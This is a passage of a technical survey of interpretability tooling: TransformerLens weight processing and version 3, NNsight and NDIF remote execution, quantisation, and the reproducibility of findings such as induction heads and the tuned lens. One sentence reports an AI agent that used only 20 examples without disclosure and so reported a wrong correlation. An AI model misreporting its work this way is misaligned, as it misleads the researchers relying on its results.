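Even a perfect reimplementation can produce different activations from the original model if the library changes the weights. TransformerLens versions 1 and 2 did this by default when loading a model, using weight processing to convert the weights into an equivalent form that is easier to analyse.

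The first step concerns layer normalisation, or LayerNorm, which transforms the stream $x_0$ in four steps before a component reads it:

$$x_1 = x_0 - \text{mean}(x_0), \quad x_2 = \frac{x_1}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x_1^2)}}, \quad x_3 = x_2 \odot w, \quad x_4 = x_3 + b$$

Here $w$ and $b$ are learned vectors, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The component then multiplies $x_4$ by its matrix $W$ and adds an offset $B$. TransformerLens writes vectors as rows, so the vector goes on the left. *Further Comments*, the library's notes on these steps, shows that the learned parts can move into the next matrix:

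$$x_4 W + B = x_2 W_{\text{eff}} + B_{\text{eff}}, \qquad W_{\text{eff}} = \text{diag}(w)\,W, \qquad B_{\text{eff}} = B + bW$$

This is called folding. It leaves the residual stream alone, but a hook placed after the normalisation now records $x_2$ instead of $x_4$.

Folding prevents a common mistake in measuring how much a vector in the stream raises one token's logit. Suppose the normalised vector is $(1, -1)$, $w = (2, 0.5)$, $b = 0$, and the token's column in the unembedding matrix is $(1, 1)$. The true logit is $2 \times 1 - 0.5 \times 1 = 1.5$. Multiplying the normalised vector by the raw column leaves out $w$ and gives 0. After folding, the column is $(2, 0.5)$, and the same multiplication gives 1.5.

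### Centring the weights

LayerNorm begins by subtracting the mean, so adding the same number to every entry of the stream has no effect on any component that reads it. TransformerLens therefore removes this part from every matrix that writes to the stream. If each row of $W$ holds a vector of $n$ entries that the component can write, the change is:

$$W_{ij} \leftarrow W_{ij} - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} W_{ik}$$

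A component that used to write $(4, 2, 0)$ now writes $(2, 0, -2)$. The next LayerNorm turns both into $(1.22, 0, -1.22)$, so the model's predictions stay the same. But the vector's length falls from 4.47 to 2.83, and its cosine similarity with other vectors can change too.

The third step applies the same formula to the unembedding matrix, with one column per vocabulary token, so that the logits at each position average zero. The softmax function ignores a constant added to every logit:

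$$\frac{e^{\ell_i + c}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j + c}} = \frac{e^c\, e^{\ell_i}}{e^c \sum_j e^{\ell_j}} = \frac{e^{\ell_i}}{\sum_j e^{\ell_j}}$$

The table works through a made-up model with three tokens in its vocabulary and two heads that supply all of its logits.

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head A, raw weights | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Head B, raw weights | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Logits, raw weights | 2 | 1 | 0 |
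| Head A, centred | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Head B, centred | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Logits, centred | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Probability in both cases | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 |

Head A raises the logits of all three tokens equally, so it has no effect on the prediction. The centred scores show this directly, but with the raw weights head A seems to supply the winning token's whole logit. Under either setting, head A contributes 0 to the logit difference between tokens 1 and 2, and head B contributes 1. This is another reason to measure patching with the logit difference.

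A fourth step moves each head's value bias, a constant that the head adds to the information it gathers, into one offset for the whole attention layer:

$$b_O^{\text{new}} = b_O + \sum_h b_V^{h}\, W_O^{h}$$

Here $b_V^h$ is the bias of head $h$, $W_O^h$ is the matrix through which the head writes to the stream, and $b_O$ is the layer's existing offset. The sum is exact because a head's attention weights add up to 1, so the bias contributes the same constant whatever the head attends to.

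Moving a head's constant into the layer's offset can change the result of an ablation. In GPT-2 with raw weights, setting the head's output to zero also removes its constant. After processing, the constant stays in the offset, so the ablated model produces different output. Patching in the head's output from another prompt avoids the difference, because the constant is the same in both runs.

### Models that cannot take every step

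Llama, Mistral and many other recent models use RMSNorm, which divides by the vector's size without first subtracting the mean:

$$x_2 = \frac{x_0}{\sqrt{\text{mean}(x_0^2)}}$$

RMSNorm turns the vector $(4, 2, 0)$ into $(1.55, 0.77, 0)$ and the centred vector $(2, 0, -2)$ into $(1.22, 0, -1.22)$. Later components would receive different inputs, so centring the writing weights would change what the model computes. Folding still works because RMSNorm also has a learned $w$, but it has no $b$ to fold. According to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.weight_processing* module, users should turn off bias folding for these models, along with a related step that centres the matrices reading from the stream, because that step also assumes an input with a mean of zero.

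The loading code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* turns off folding and the centring of writing weights for OLMo 2, and prints a warning. OLMo 2 normalises each component's output instead of its input, so no matrix follows the normalisation for its weights to be folded into. The code also doesn't centre the unembedding in models that squash their logits with a function such as $c \tanh(\ell / c)$, because adding a constant to every logit before the squashing changes the differences between them afterwards.

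The same loading command in version 2 therefore gives fully processed weights for Pythia and largely raw ones for OLMo 2. A researcher who compares the lengths of residual stream vectors in the two families would partly measure this difference in processing.

### TransformerLens 3.0

TransformerLens switched from rewriting models to wrapping them in version 3.0, which Larson announced on 17 April 2026. Its new loading system, TransformerBridge, keeps the Hugging Face model and adds the usual hook points through an architecture adapter, which is code that records which part of an architecture is the attention module, which is the MLP, and so on. One adapter works for every model with that architecture. The release included adapters for 48 architectures, covering about 9,000 models, while version 2.0 supported roughly two dozen model families when it came out.

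To load a model, `boot_transformers` fetches it from Hugging Face, selects the adapter, translates settings such as the number of heads into the library's own terms, and registers the hook points. The bridge also separates the queries, keys and values in models that compute them together.

Wrapping a model still allows the kinds of mistake that affected the rewritten models, because a person has to write the adapter. TransformerLens' *Debugging Numerical Divergence* lists the usual reasons a wrapped model disagrees with Hugging Face. The most common is a wrong rotary base or scaling. Others are splitting the heads incorrectly and leaving out the factor by which Gemma and T5 multiply their embeddings.

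The bridge also uses eager attention so that hooks can reach the attention weights. For example, the Apertus adapter switches the Hugging Face model to eager attention to match, according to TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*. Many models normally run a faster version of attention, which should give the same results up to rounding.

The project now tests each adapter's outputs against the original model's and publishes the results. TransformerLens' *TransformerBridge Models* lists a status and verification date for each model, though the tests of text quality use only English. The tests are designed for transformers, so Mamba, a recurrent model, has its own set of 81 tests.

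### One notebook, two sets of activations

By default, the bridge keeps Hugging Face's raw weights. The old loading function, `HookedTransformer.from_pretrained`, still works in version 3 and still processes them, so installing the upgrade need not change a notebook's numbers. They change when the researcher replaces the loading line:

```python
# Version 2: processed weights
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer
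model = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("gpt2")

# Version 3: raw weights
from transformer_lens.model_bridge import TransformerBridge
model = TransformerBridge.boot_transformers("openai-community/gpt2")
```

The rest of the notebook runs as before, but `cache["blocks.0.hook_resid_pre"]` returns a tensor of the same shape with different values. In GPT-2, the values differ before the first layer because the old default also centred the token and position embeddings. The table shows which results on GPT-2 still hold after the change.

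| Result | After the loading line changes |
|---|---|
| Probability of the next token | Same, apart from rounding |
| Difference between two logits | Same, apart from rounding |
| Patching from another prompt, scored by logit difference | Same, apart from rounding |
| Logit of a single token | Moves by the same amount as every other logit at that position |
| Length of a residual stream vector | Usually larger |
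| One head's contribution to one token's logit | Can change in size or sign |
| Output after setting one head to zero | Can change |

In TransformerLens, calling `model.enable_compatibility_mode()` after the new loading line applies the old processing. Users can also switch off individual steps, or pass `no_processing=True` to keep the raw weights while still using the rest of the compatibility layer.

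The setting also matters for anything trained on saved activations, such as a probe or sparse autoencoder, which needs the processing settings used in its training. A probe or autoencoder trained on centred activations from GPT-2 will receive shifted inputs if it runs on the bridge's raw ones. The program will still run, but the autoencoder may activate the wrong features.

Larson hopes to make the bridge the only way to load models, and the documentation now lists the old function for removal in the next major version. But the bridge launched without the old function's options to load only a model's first few layers or to split a model across GPUs with the library's own setting.

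### Rounding errors and mixture-of-experts models

Processed and raw weights are mathematically equivalent, but multiplying two weights and storing the product adds a small rounding error, which is larger when numbers have fewer bits. TransformerLens prints a warning that advises users to skip processing when they load a model below 32-bit precision.

For values between 16 and 32, the fp16 format can store only multiples of about 0.016, and bf16 only multiples of 0.125. A study that stores logits in this range in bf16 therefore cannot accurately measure the effect of a component that changes a logit by 0.05. Comparing small effects safely requires 32-bit logits, preferably with the model also running in 32-bit.

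Mixture-of-experts models such as OLMoE can amplify small errors. A router scores several MLP blocks, called experts, and sends each token through the few with the highest scores. Suppose a model uses the top two, and the second and third experts score 1.0004 and 1.0001. A rounding error of 0.0005 can swap them. The token then goes through a different expert, which may change the output by far more than the rounding error.

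TransformerLens' *Special Cases* reports that, in a half-precision test on Mixtral, a mixture-of-experts model, the absolute errors in the logits relative to the original model had a standard deviation of about 0.002. Errors of that size are negligible beside a logit difference of several units, but they could be larger than the effect of a minor component. Because the standard deviation covers many tokens, it can also obscure much larger errors at a few tokens where an expert switched. The library's advice is to skip weight processing or use higher precision. Researchers patching such a model can also record which experts each token used, to separate the effect of the patch from that of an accidental switch.

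### Checks before an experiment

1. **Compare the predictions with the original model's.** Use the same token IDs for both, because TransformerLens adds a start marker to most prompts by default. Compare log-probabilities instead of logits, since centring changes the logits:

```python
import torch
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM
from transformer_lens import HookedTransformer

original = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("EleutherAI/pythia-160m").float()
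library = HookedTransformer.from_pretrained("pythia-160m", device="cpu")
tokens = library.to_tokens("When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to")

with torch.no_grad():
    a = original(tokens).logits.log_softmax(dim=-1)
    b = library(tokens).log_softmax(dim=-1)
print((a - b).abs().max())
```

The largest difference between the two models' outputs should be far smaller than any effect the study will report. Repeating the test on a prompt of several hundred tokens can catch errors in the rotary position embeddings. If the models disagree, the fault is in the first layer after which their residual streams differ, when the library's version is loaded without weight processing. For most models, Hugging Face saves the last layer's residual stream after the final normalisation, so that layer's saved values will not match even if the models agree.

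2. **Test that an intervention does what it should.** Replacing an activation with itself should leave the output unchanged. Setting the residual stream to zero in one layer should change the output for every prompt in the batch, which would have exposed the 4.54 fault.

3. **Record the set-up.** Note the versions of the interpretability library, transformers and PyTorch, the identifier of the model files, the number format, the processing flags and whether prompts began with a start marker. Note the processor too. The TransformerLens code carries a warning that MPS, which runs models on the graphics chips in Apple computers, may give wrong results without an error.

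## How are experiments run on models too large for a researcher's own machine?

A 16-bit model with more than about 33 billion parameters does not fit on one 80 GB GPU, so the software has to split it across several. Ordinary hooks can then fail, or operate on the wrong values without raising an error.

### What splitting a model does to a hook

The simplest way to split a model is to put whole layers on different GPUs. Each activation stays in one piece, so ordinary hooks still work, although the researcher's code has to move tensors to the same GPU before combining them. The layers run in sequence, so most of the GPUs are idle at any moment.

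Large models usually run faster with tensor parallelism, in which every GPU holds a slice of each matrix and all of them work on the same layer at once. A hook then runs separately on each GPU and may receive only that GPU's slice of the activations. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, has 14,336 neurons in each MLP. If four GPUs split them, each holds 3,584, and neuron 5,490 becomes index 1,906 on the second GPU. A hook that edits index 5,490 crashes because no slice is that long, while one that edits index 394 runs on all four GPUs and changes neurons 394, 3,978, 7,562 and 11,146.

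To compute the MLP's output, each GPU multiplies its own neurons by its part of the second matrix, and the program then adds the four results. A hook that runs before the addition records a partial sum, which is not an activation of the model.

Researchers can write their own code to run experiments on a model split across several GPUs. Desai, Huang and Zhu (2026), in *Distributed Interpretability and Control for Large Language Models*, built the logit lens and steering (adding a fixed vector to push the model towards a behaviour) into a tensor-parallel model, and ran Llama 3.1 70B on four 48 GB GPUs. Their code records only the newest token's vectors at each step and applies the unembedding after the model finishes generating. For a 1,500-token reply, storing one vector per token from each of the 80 layers takes about 2 GB, whereas storing a score for every token in the vocabulary would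 take about 16 times as much.

On Llama-3.1-8B, Desai and colleagues' system generated and analysed 100 tokens in 4 seconds, against 166 seconds for an earlier tool on the same four GPUs. The earlier tool ran the model again for every layer, so the comparison mainly measures the time saved by running it once. They had to adjust the code for each model family, and a researcher who wanted to patch individual heads would have to write more model-specific code.

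### An experiment written before the model runs

With NNsight, the researcher writes down what to read and change in the model, and the library does it during the run, possibly on another computer. The code below makes the "truth" to "lie" edit that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues tried on Llama-3.1-8B, adapted to the class names in the November 2026 release. Remote use also requires a free access key.

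```python
from nnsight import TransformersModel

model = TransformersModel("meta-llama/Llama-3.1-8B")
neurons = [394, 5490, 8929]

with model.trace("The truth is the", remote=True):
    model.model.layers[16].mlp.down_proj.input[:, -1, neurons] = 10
    logits = model.output.logits.save()

print(model.tokenizer.decode(logits[0, -1].argmax()))
```

When a researcher creates a model object, NNsight fetches the configuration and tokenizer and builds a copy of the model without its weights, so the matrices have shapes but no numbers. A laptop can therefore hold the description of a 405-billion-parameter model.

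The `with` line opens the tracing context. Inside it, every module's `input` and `output` stand for values that do not exist yet, and the next line records an edit to three of them at the last token. The model runs only after the block ends (deferred execution), when NNsight attaches PyTorch hooks to the modules used in the block, runs the model and removes the hooks.

NNsight deletes each intermediate value once no remaining step needs it, unless the code calls `.save()` on that value. Here the code saves the logits but not the layer-16 neurons, so only the logits are available to the last line.

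Because execution is deferred, a mistake in the block may appear only when the model runs, perhaps after a wait for a remote server. NNsight can check for some mistakes before the run by passing fake tensors through the empty model. These tensors have a shape and number format but no contents, so the check would catch an index beyond the end of a vector, but not an edit to the wrong token.

### The intervention graph

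In the design that Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe, NNsight turns the block into an intervention graph. The model's own computation is already a graph, made of values $V$ and the operations $A$ that connect them. The researcher's code adds its own values $V'$ and operations $A'$, and two kinds of link join them to the model:

$$\text{getters: } \mathcal{G} \subseteq V \times A', \qquad \text{setters: } \mathcal{S} \subseteq V' \times A$$

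A getter carries one of the model's values to an operation in the experiment, and a setter carries a value from the experiment back into the model. In the example, a getter takes the neuron activations of layer 16 to an operation that sets three of them to 10. A setter then passes the altered vector to `down_proj`, the MLP's second matrix, and another getter takes the model's final output to the save operation.

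The combined graph must not contain a loop. If a researcher used the residual stream after layer 20 to calculate an edit to layer 5 in the same run, each layer would depend on the other, and neither could be calculated. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues therefore require that, for a getter reading $v_i$ and a setter writing into operation $a_l$, the model has no path from $a_l$ to $v_i$. The experiment's own steps must also contain no path that starts at the value being written and ends at the operation that does the reading.

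This rule makes sense only within a single edit. The example changes layer 16 and then reads the final output, which depends on layer 16, but this creates no loop because the saved output does not feed back into the edit. Reading an earlier layer and writing to a later one is also safe. *OrigaMI* (2026), which presents a system for serving models with built-in interpretability tools, gives the example of checking whether an activation meets a condition and, if it does, adding a vector at a later layer to make the model refuse.

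Using layer 20's activations to edit layer 5 takes two runs, because layer 5 is computed first. NNsight can group several runs into a session, so a later run can use values from an earlier one without the researcher having to download them.

In the current release, according to nnsight's package page, the code in the block receives the real tensor when the model reaches that module, so researchers can use ordinary Python on it. They write the steps in the order the model reaches them.

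### How the National Deep Inference Fabric runs it

Without `remote=True`, NNsight loads the weights and runs the experiment on the researcher's own machine. With it, NNsight sends the experiment to the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service that Northeastern University runs with funding from the US National Science Foundation. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues describe the steps for a model split over many GPUs:

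1. NDIF's server receives the intervention graph and puts it in the queue for the requested model, which is already in memory.
2. The first GPU process handling the model passes the whole graph to all the others. Each process holds only its slice of the weights.
3. When the experiment needs an activation, NDIF gathers the slices into one complete tensor, applies the edit and splits the tensor again.
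4. The first process puts the saved values in a store and notifies the researcher's program, which downloads them.

Because of the third step, the index 5,490 refers to the same neuron however many GPUs share the model, and the same code works on an 8-billion-parameter model and a 405-billion-parameter one, apart from the layer and neuron numbers.

NDIF lets many researchers share one copy of each model. If ten of them each loaded their own copy of Llama 3.1 405B in 16-bit format, they would need 130 GPUs with 80 GB of memory instead of 13. NDIF runs their requests one after another, and an edit lasts for only one run, so it cannot affect the next user's results. Users work with a copy of the parameters and cannot change the originals. They also need permission from the model's developer, which NNsight checks by fetching the model's configuration from Hugging Face. Anthropic's Garçon, by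 contrast, let researchers run any code on the server, so each user needed a separate copy of the model.

NDIF's *Cracking open AI's black box* labels Llama 3.1 8B and 70B "hot", and Llama 3.1 405B and the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek R1 "warm", which presumably means that NDIF loads the larger two on request. It lists the hardware as one machine with eight H200 GPUs and six machines with four A40s each. The eight H200s have about 1,130 GB of memory in total, enough for the 405B model but not for that model and DeepSeek R1 together.

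NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* also lists GPT-J, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20B and an image generator, and offers to deploy other models, including checkpoints, on demand. That could help with the larger Pythia models, whose checkpoints take up terabytes. The available models change, and NDIF's *Get Started* directs users to a status page with the current list. People who do not program can run some experiments in a browser tool called Workbench.

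### Is the remote service faster?

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared NDIF with running NNsight on a cluster machine with four 80 GB-class H100 GPUs. They timed how long each took to make a model ready and then to patch one batch of 32 prompts from the indirect-object task. The last column, calculated from their figures, divides the loading time NDIF saves by the extra time NDIF takes per batch. This gives the number of batches after which the cluster machine catches up.

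| Model | Own machine: load (s) | Own machine: patch (s) | NDIF: get ready (s) | NDIF: patch (s) | Batches until equal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-350M | 0.85 | 0.04 | 0.30 | 0.59 | 1 |
| OPT-6.7B | 3.47 | 0.26 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 11 |
| OPT-66B | 23.70 | 1.89 | 0.42 | 2.74 | 27 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 5.99 | 0.33 | 0.52 | 1.00 | 8 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.62 | 1.99 | 0.70 | 2.37 | 114 |

NDIF saves time by keeping the model loaded, but sending the request and fetching the result adds about 0.3 to 0.9 seconds to each batch. The researchers report that remote execution is faster for models of 3 billion parameters or more, though by their own figures the break-even point for a single batch is nearer 350 million.

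A full patching experiment takes much longer than one batch. Patching each of Llama 3.1 70B's 80 layers at each of eight tokens takes 640 runs, so a researcher who already has the GPUs would finish sooner on them than on a remote server. Sending all the runs in one session would narrow the difference, because the program would contact the server only once.

The benchmark also leaves out waiting time. A cluster job may sit in a queue for GPUs, and a request to NDIF waits behind other users' requests. In a separate test, the researchers simulated up to 100 users at once requesting one layer's output from Llama-3.1-8B, with prompts of no more than 24 tokens. The median response time rose roughly linearly with the number of users and became less predictable. Longer experiments would presumably make other users wait longer.

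NNsight is about as fast as the alternatives when it runs locally. Patching Llama-3.1-8B took between 0.33 and 0.35 seconds with NNsight, baukit, pyvene and TransformerLens. TransformerLens took about three times as long as the others to load the model, probably because the version tested converted the weights to its own format.

### Petals and the cost of moving activations

With Petals, volunteers each load a few layers of a large model on their own GPUs, and a user's activations pass from one volunteer's computer to the next. To change the residual stream, a researcher receives it at the chosen layer, edits it locally and sends it back. A researcher who wants to change something inside a layer can host that layer.

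Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues ran private copies of Petals and NDIF on a server with one RTX A6000 GPU and about 60 MB per second of network bandwidth. The two systems were about equally fast at ordinary prediction when both returned the final vectors. NDIF was significantly faster at activation patching because it made the edit and calculated the logit difference on the server, then returned only the result.

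The size of the activations explains the difference. For 32 prompts of 15 tokens, the residual stream of a 70B Llama model at one layer is 7.9 MB, which takes about 0.13 seconds to transfer in each direction at that speed. With 1,000-token prompts, it is 524 MB and takes almost 9 seconds each way. The logit differences for all 32 prompts total 128 bytes.

NDIF loses this advantage if the researcher saves everything. The residual stream at all 80 layers for 100 prompts of 1,000 tokens is about 131 GB, which takes 36 minutes to download at 60 MB per second. As with Garçon, it is better to calculate scores or averages, or even train a probe, on the server and save only the results.

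### Fitting a model by storing fewer bits

Researchers can also shrink the model until it fits on the GPUs they have. Quantisation stores each weight as a small whole number $q$ and shares a scale $s$ across a block of weights:

$$q = \text{round}(w / s), \qquad \hat w = s\,q$$

A symmetric four-bit scheme represents each weight as a whole number from −7 to 7 multiplied by a scale $s$. For the weights 0.70, 0.12, −0.33 and 0.04, $s$ is 0.70 / 7 = 0.1, and the model computes with 0.7, 0.1, −0.3 and 0. With eight bits, $s$ is about 0.0055 and the weights become 0.700, 0.121, −0.331 and 0.039. Practical methods choose the blocks and scales more cleverly, but they still round the weights.

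The saving is large. With the same 20% allowance for running the model, the number of 80 GB GPUs needed is:

| Model | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 13 | 7 | 4 |

A researcher who quantises a model is studying a slightly different one. Its activations differ from the original's from the first layer onwards, and a head with a small effect in one version may have none in the other. Patching compares two runs of the same quantised model, so some of the error may cancel, but there is little evidence on how much. Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues (2025), in *eDIF*, list the effect of quantisation on activation analysis, probing and causal tracing as a question for future work.

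A researcher can get some idea of whether 4-bit quantization changes an experiment's results by running it on Llama-3.1-8B in both 16-bit and 4-bit form, since both fit on one GPU. If the important layers and heads agree, the 4-bit version of the larger model is a reasonable place to explore. The main results should still be checked on the larger model in 16-bit form, which may take only a few hours of rented GPUs or a few requests to NDIF.

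### Choosing between them

Renting GPUs gives the researcher the most control but costs the most. At an illustrative price of $3 per GPU-hour, thirteen GPUs cost $312 for an eight-hour day, including the time the researcher spends reading results. Running a 4-bit version of the model on four GPUs would cost $96 for the same day.

| Option | Cost to the researcher | Closeness to the released model | Control |
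|---|---|---|---|
| NDIF | Free, with a queue | Same weights, if NDIF loads them without quantising | Any read or edit NNsight supports, on hosted models |
| Rented GPUs | Highest | Same weights, in any number format | Complete, but the researcher manages the split |
| Quantised weights | A third of the GPUs or fewer at 4 bits | Rounded weights | Complete |
| Petals | Free use of volunteers' GPUs | Depends on how volunteers load the layers | Residual stream between layers; more in layers the researcher hosts |

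Petals users also have to trust that every volunteer's computer is running the right weights. Researchers with their own GPUs can avoid some of the engineering by adding interpretability tools to software that serves models efficiently. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) is a plug-in for one such program, vLLM. It saves the activations of selected layers or steers the model according to a configuration file. NNsight also supports vLLM.

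For many projects, it takes the fewest resources to write and test the code on a small model locally, then add `remote=True` and change the model's name. NDIF's *The Fabric* recommends this approach, which also keeps users from occupying a shared model while they debug.

### Depending on a shared service

Users of a hosted service can study only the models it runs, and its GPUs limit how many it can run at once. Heithoff and colleagues ran the European pilot of NDIF's software for 16 researchers between May and June 2025, on a server with eight 48 GB GPUs. GPT-2 Small took up one GPU, an 8B model two and a 70B model five, so those three models filled the server. The software could not put two models on one GPU, and much of the memory went unused. Participants asked for Qwen and Gemma models and for a way to switch models during a session.

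The pilot received more than 700 requests on its busiest day, and most succeeded. But models sometimes froze, those split over several GPUs occasionally crashed, and some activation downloads took up to 30 minutes. Few participants gave feedback, but most of those who did were positive.

Sharing also has to be safe. An intervention graph contains a limited set of operations, so a server can check what each request will do. The current release accepts ordinary Python inside the trace, so any service that runs this code has to stop it from reading other users' data or taking over the machine.

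Access and funding can change. NDIF limits its publicly funded computers to researchers and students with a US affiliation or a US collaborator. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* notes that NDIF uses the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a government programme that gives researchers computing time, and DeltaAI, a publicly funded cluster. If that support ended, code with `remote=True` would stop working for everyone who relied on NDIF.

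NHR@FAU, a German university computing centre, also offers language models to researchers. Its *Request LLM API key & documentation* warns that the centre may change the models or stop the service without notice. The centre had already switched off most of its additional models and tightened usage limits because the groups paying for the hardware needed more of it.

NNsight and NDIF's server code are public, so a university can set up its own copy of the service, as the European pilot did. Anyone with enough GPUs can also run the same trace themselves by leaving out `remote=True`. To be able to do this later, researchers should record the service's set-up as carefully as their own and keep the saved results with their code.

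## Have open models and shared tools made findings reproducible and general?

A finding about a model's internals can hold up in three senses: rerunning the published code gives the published numbers, another team independently gets the same result on the same model, or the result also appears in other models. Researchers have repeated several well-known results on small open models, but published code often fails to run as described, and results often differ between model families.

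### Rerunning the published code

Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues (2026), in *The Story is Not the Science*, tried to rerun 30 pieces of interpretability research, ten written by people and 20 by AI agents. An automated evaluator worked through a checklist for each one, and human experts did the same by hand. More than 90% of the pieces failed at least one reproducibility check.

Most of the faults were ordinary, such as missing packages and tensors of the wrong shape. One human-written repository, on removing concepts from a model, lacked the code for its probes and its adversarial tests. Another had a notebook that would not open because its file was missing a closing bracket. An agent-written study reported a correlation of 0.66, but the rerun gave 0.72. The agent had used only the first 20 examples without disclosing it, while the rerun used the whole dataset.

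The 90% figure probably overstates the problem for published papers, because agents wrote two thirds of the sample. An item also counted as failed if the evaluator failed it in any of three runs, and the checklist penalises needlessly repeated code, which doesn't affect the results. But the human-written repositories had execution errors too. An expert needed 2.2 hours on average to check one piece of work, which helps explain why peer reviewers rarely run the code.

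Rerunning code can reproduce a wrong result. *Planning or Improvisation?* (Jacopin, 2026) describes an error in the code behind earlier work on rhyme in open models. The code gave a transcoder activations from the wrong place in the network, so the earlier work reported that features for rhyming words were active at the last token. Those features were exactly zero when the transcoder received activations from the place where it was trained.

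### Induction heads outside Anthropic

Induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict what followed it, show how far outsiders can check a result from private models. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, studied 34 transformers that Anthropic had trained, the largest with 13 billion parameters. They found that induction heads form abruptly, after roughly 2.5 to 5 billion tokens of training, and that in-context learning improves in the same window. In-context learning is a model's ability to use earlier text in the prompt to predict later text. They measured it by comparing the average loss $L$ at the 50th and 500th tokens:

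$$\text{score} = L_{50} - L_{500}$$

The score rose from less than 0.15 to about 0.4 and then stayed there. A score of 0.4 means the model typically gives the correct token about $e^{0.4} \approx 1.5$ times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50.

Two experiments on small models suggested that induction heads cause the improvement in in-context learning. Removing these heads from small models without MLPs eliminated almost all of the models' in-context learning. One-layer models normally cannot form induction heads, but their in-context learning also improved when the team changed the architecture so that they could. The team did not remove heads from its largest models because of the cost, and described its evidence for those models as correlational.

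Anthropic kept the models private, so outsiders looked for the same heads elsewhere. Olsson and colleagues invited comments from other researchers and published two replications with the paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory, reported that induction heads appeared reliably in two-layer models without MLPs. He replaced each head's attention scores with a simple rule and measured how much of the head's effect on the loss remained. A rule that attended only to the previous token preserved 99% of the previous-token head's effect. A rule that attended to the first token and to exact repeats preserved about 65% of the induction head's effect, and a rule for longer repeats added another 10%.

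Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, used computing power from EleutherAI to apply the paper's test to GPT-2 and GPT-Neo. He found likely induction heads mostly from the middle layers onwards, including head 20 of layer 21 in the largest GPT-2. The gallery in TransformerLens' documentation lists Connor Kissane's partial replication of the abrupt change. Tigges and colleagues later found that the heads appear in Pythia just after 2 billion tokens of training, close to the window Anthropic reported.

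These studies are good evidence that induction heads exist in many models and form early in training, but they don't establish the larger hypothesis that the heads account for most in-context learning in large models. *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (2024) still described it as an interesting coincidence that the heads form at about the same time as the loss changes.

*In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (2026) tested the hypothesis by excluding from the training loss every token that an induction head could predict. The resulting models had fewer and weaker induction heads and showed no abrupt change. They still learned tasks whose answers do not appear in the prompt, so strong induction heads are not necessary for that kind of in-context learning. This is consistent with the original measurements, because Olsson and colleagues' score averages over ordinary text, and in the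 *Harry Potter* passage they examined, most of the improvement came at repeated words.

### Repeating a result on the same model

Because anyone can download GPT-2 Small, researchers can repeat a study on exactly the same weights. Wang and colleagues studied the model on the indirect-object task and identified three heads that copy the right name to the output and two that work against it. *MURANO* (Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues, 2026) revisited the task, patching every head in turn. Patching the three copying heads lowered the logit difference most, and patching the two opposing heads raised it most.

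Some finer details did not hold. Wang and colleagues had reported that a group of S-inhibition heads guides the copying heads through their queries. Patching that path weakened two copying heads, by 28.9% and 22.8% of the gap between the clean and corrupted scores, but strengthened the third by 4.9%. Replacing the outputs of all three copying heads with their averages raised the logit difference only slightly, from 3.484 to 3.520. Other heads may have compensated, so this result does not show that the three are necessary.

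Bayat Makou and colleagues also repeated a study of how LLaMA-2-13B represents truth. The method finds a direction by subtracting the average activation on false statements from the average on true ones. Adding this direction to the activations for false statements should make the model call them true. Doing so closed 88% of the gap between the model's scores for true and false statements, against 85% in the original study. Subtracting the direction from the activations for true statements gave 98%, against 97%. Probe accuracy matched less closely, differing by up to 10.5 percentage points across 24 comparisons. Since the weights were the same, these differences must come from the data, settings or code.

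### From the logit lens to the tuned lens

A result that holds on GPT-2 may fail on other models. One example is the logit lens, which reads a prediction straight from a middle layer. By 2021 nostalgebraist, who had introduced it on GPT-2, had found that it extracted little from GPT-Neo. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found similar problems with BLOOM and the smallest OPT model in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*. In more than half the layers of both models, the lens's top prediction was often the token the model had just read.

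They also measured the lens's bias. For each layer, they averaged the probability that the lens gives each vocabulary token over a large text sample and compared this with the same average for the model's real output. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the two averages differed by about 4 to 5 bits at most layers. By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia-160M and Pythia-12B differ by only 0.0068 bits.

Belrose and colleagues gave two reasons. The logit lens skips the later layers as if they added nothing, when their average contribution may be far from zero. The way a model represents information also drifts from layer to layer. In Pythia-12B, for example, two dimensions of the residual stream begin to vary enormously at layer 4. The tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix $A_l$ and a vector $b_l$ for each layer:

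$$p^{l}_i = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{LN}(A_l x^{l}_i + b_l)\big)$$

Training keeps the model's weights fixed and adjusts only $A_l$ and $b_l$ to bring the lens's prediction as close as possible to the model's final one. Belrose and colleagues tested the tuned lens on models of up to 20 billion parameters. In the Pythia models and GPT-NeoX-20B, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every depth. A lens trained on LLaMA-13B also did about as well on conversations with Vicuna, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA-13B, as a lens trained on Vicuna itself.

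The idea that predictions build up layer by layer therefore generalised better than the original way of reading them. The tuned lens is trained to predict the final answer, so it could rely on information that the model does not use. To test this, the team removed from the model the activation directions that most influenced the lens. This tended to change the model's output disproportionately too.

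The tuned lens also takes more resources than the logit lens, which needs no training. For GPT-NeoX-20B, each layer's matrix has $6{,}144^2$ (about 38 million) entries, or more than 1.6 billion across the whole model. Training also requires suitable text. Belrose and colleagues used held-out training data where they could, but a member of Meta's OPT team had to help them with OPT because its data is private.

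### Four measures on 21 models

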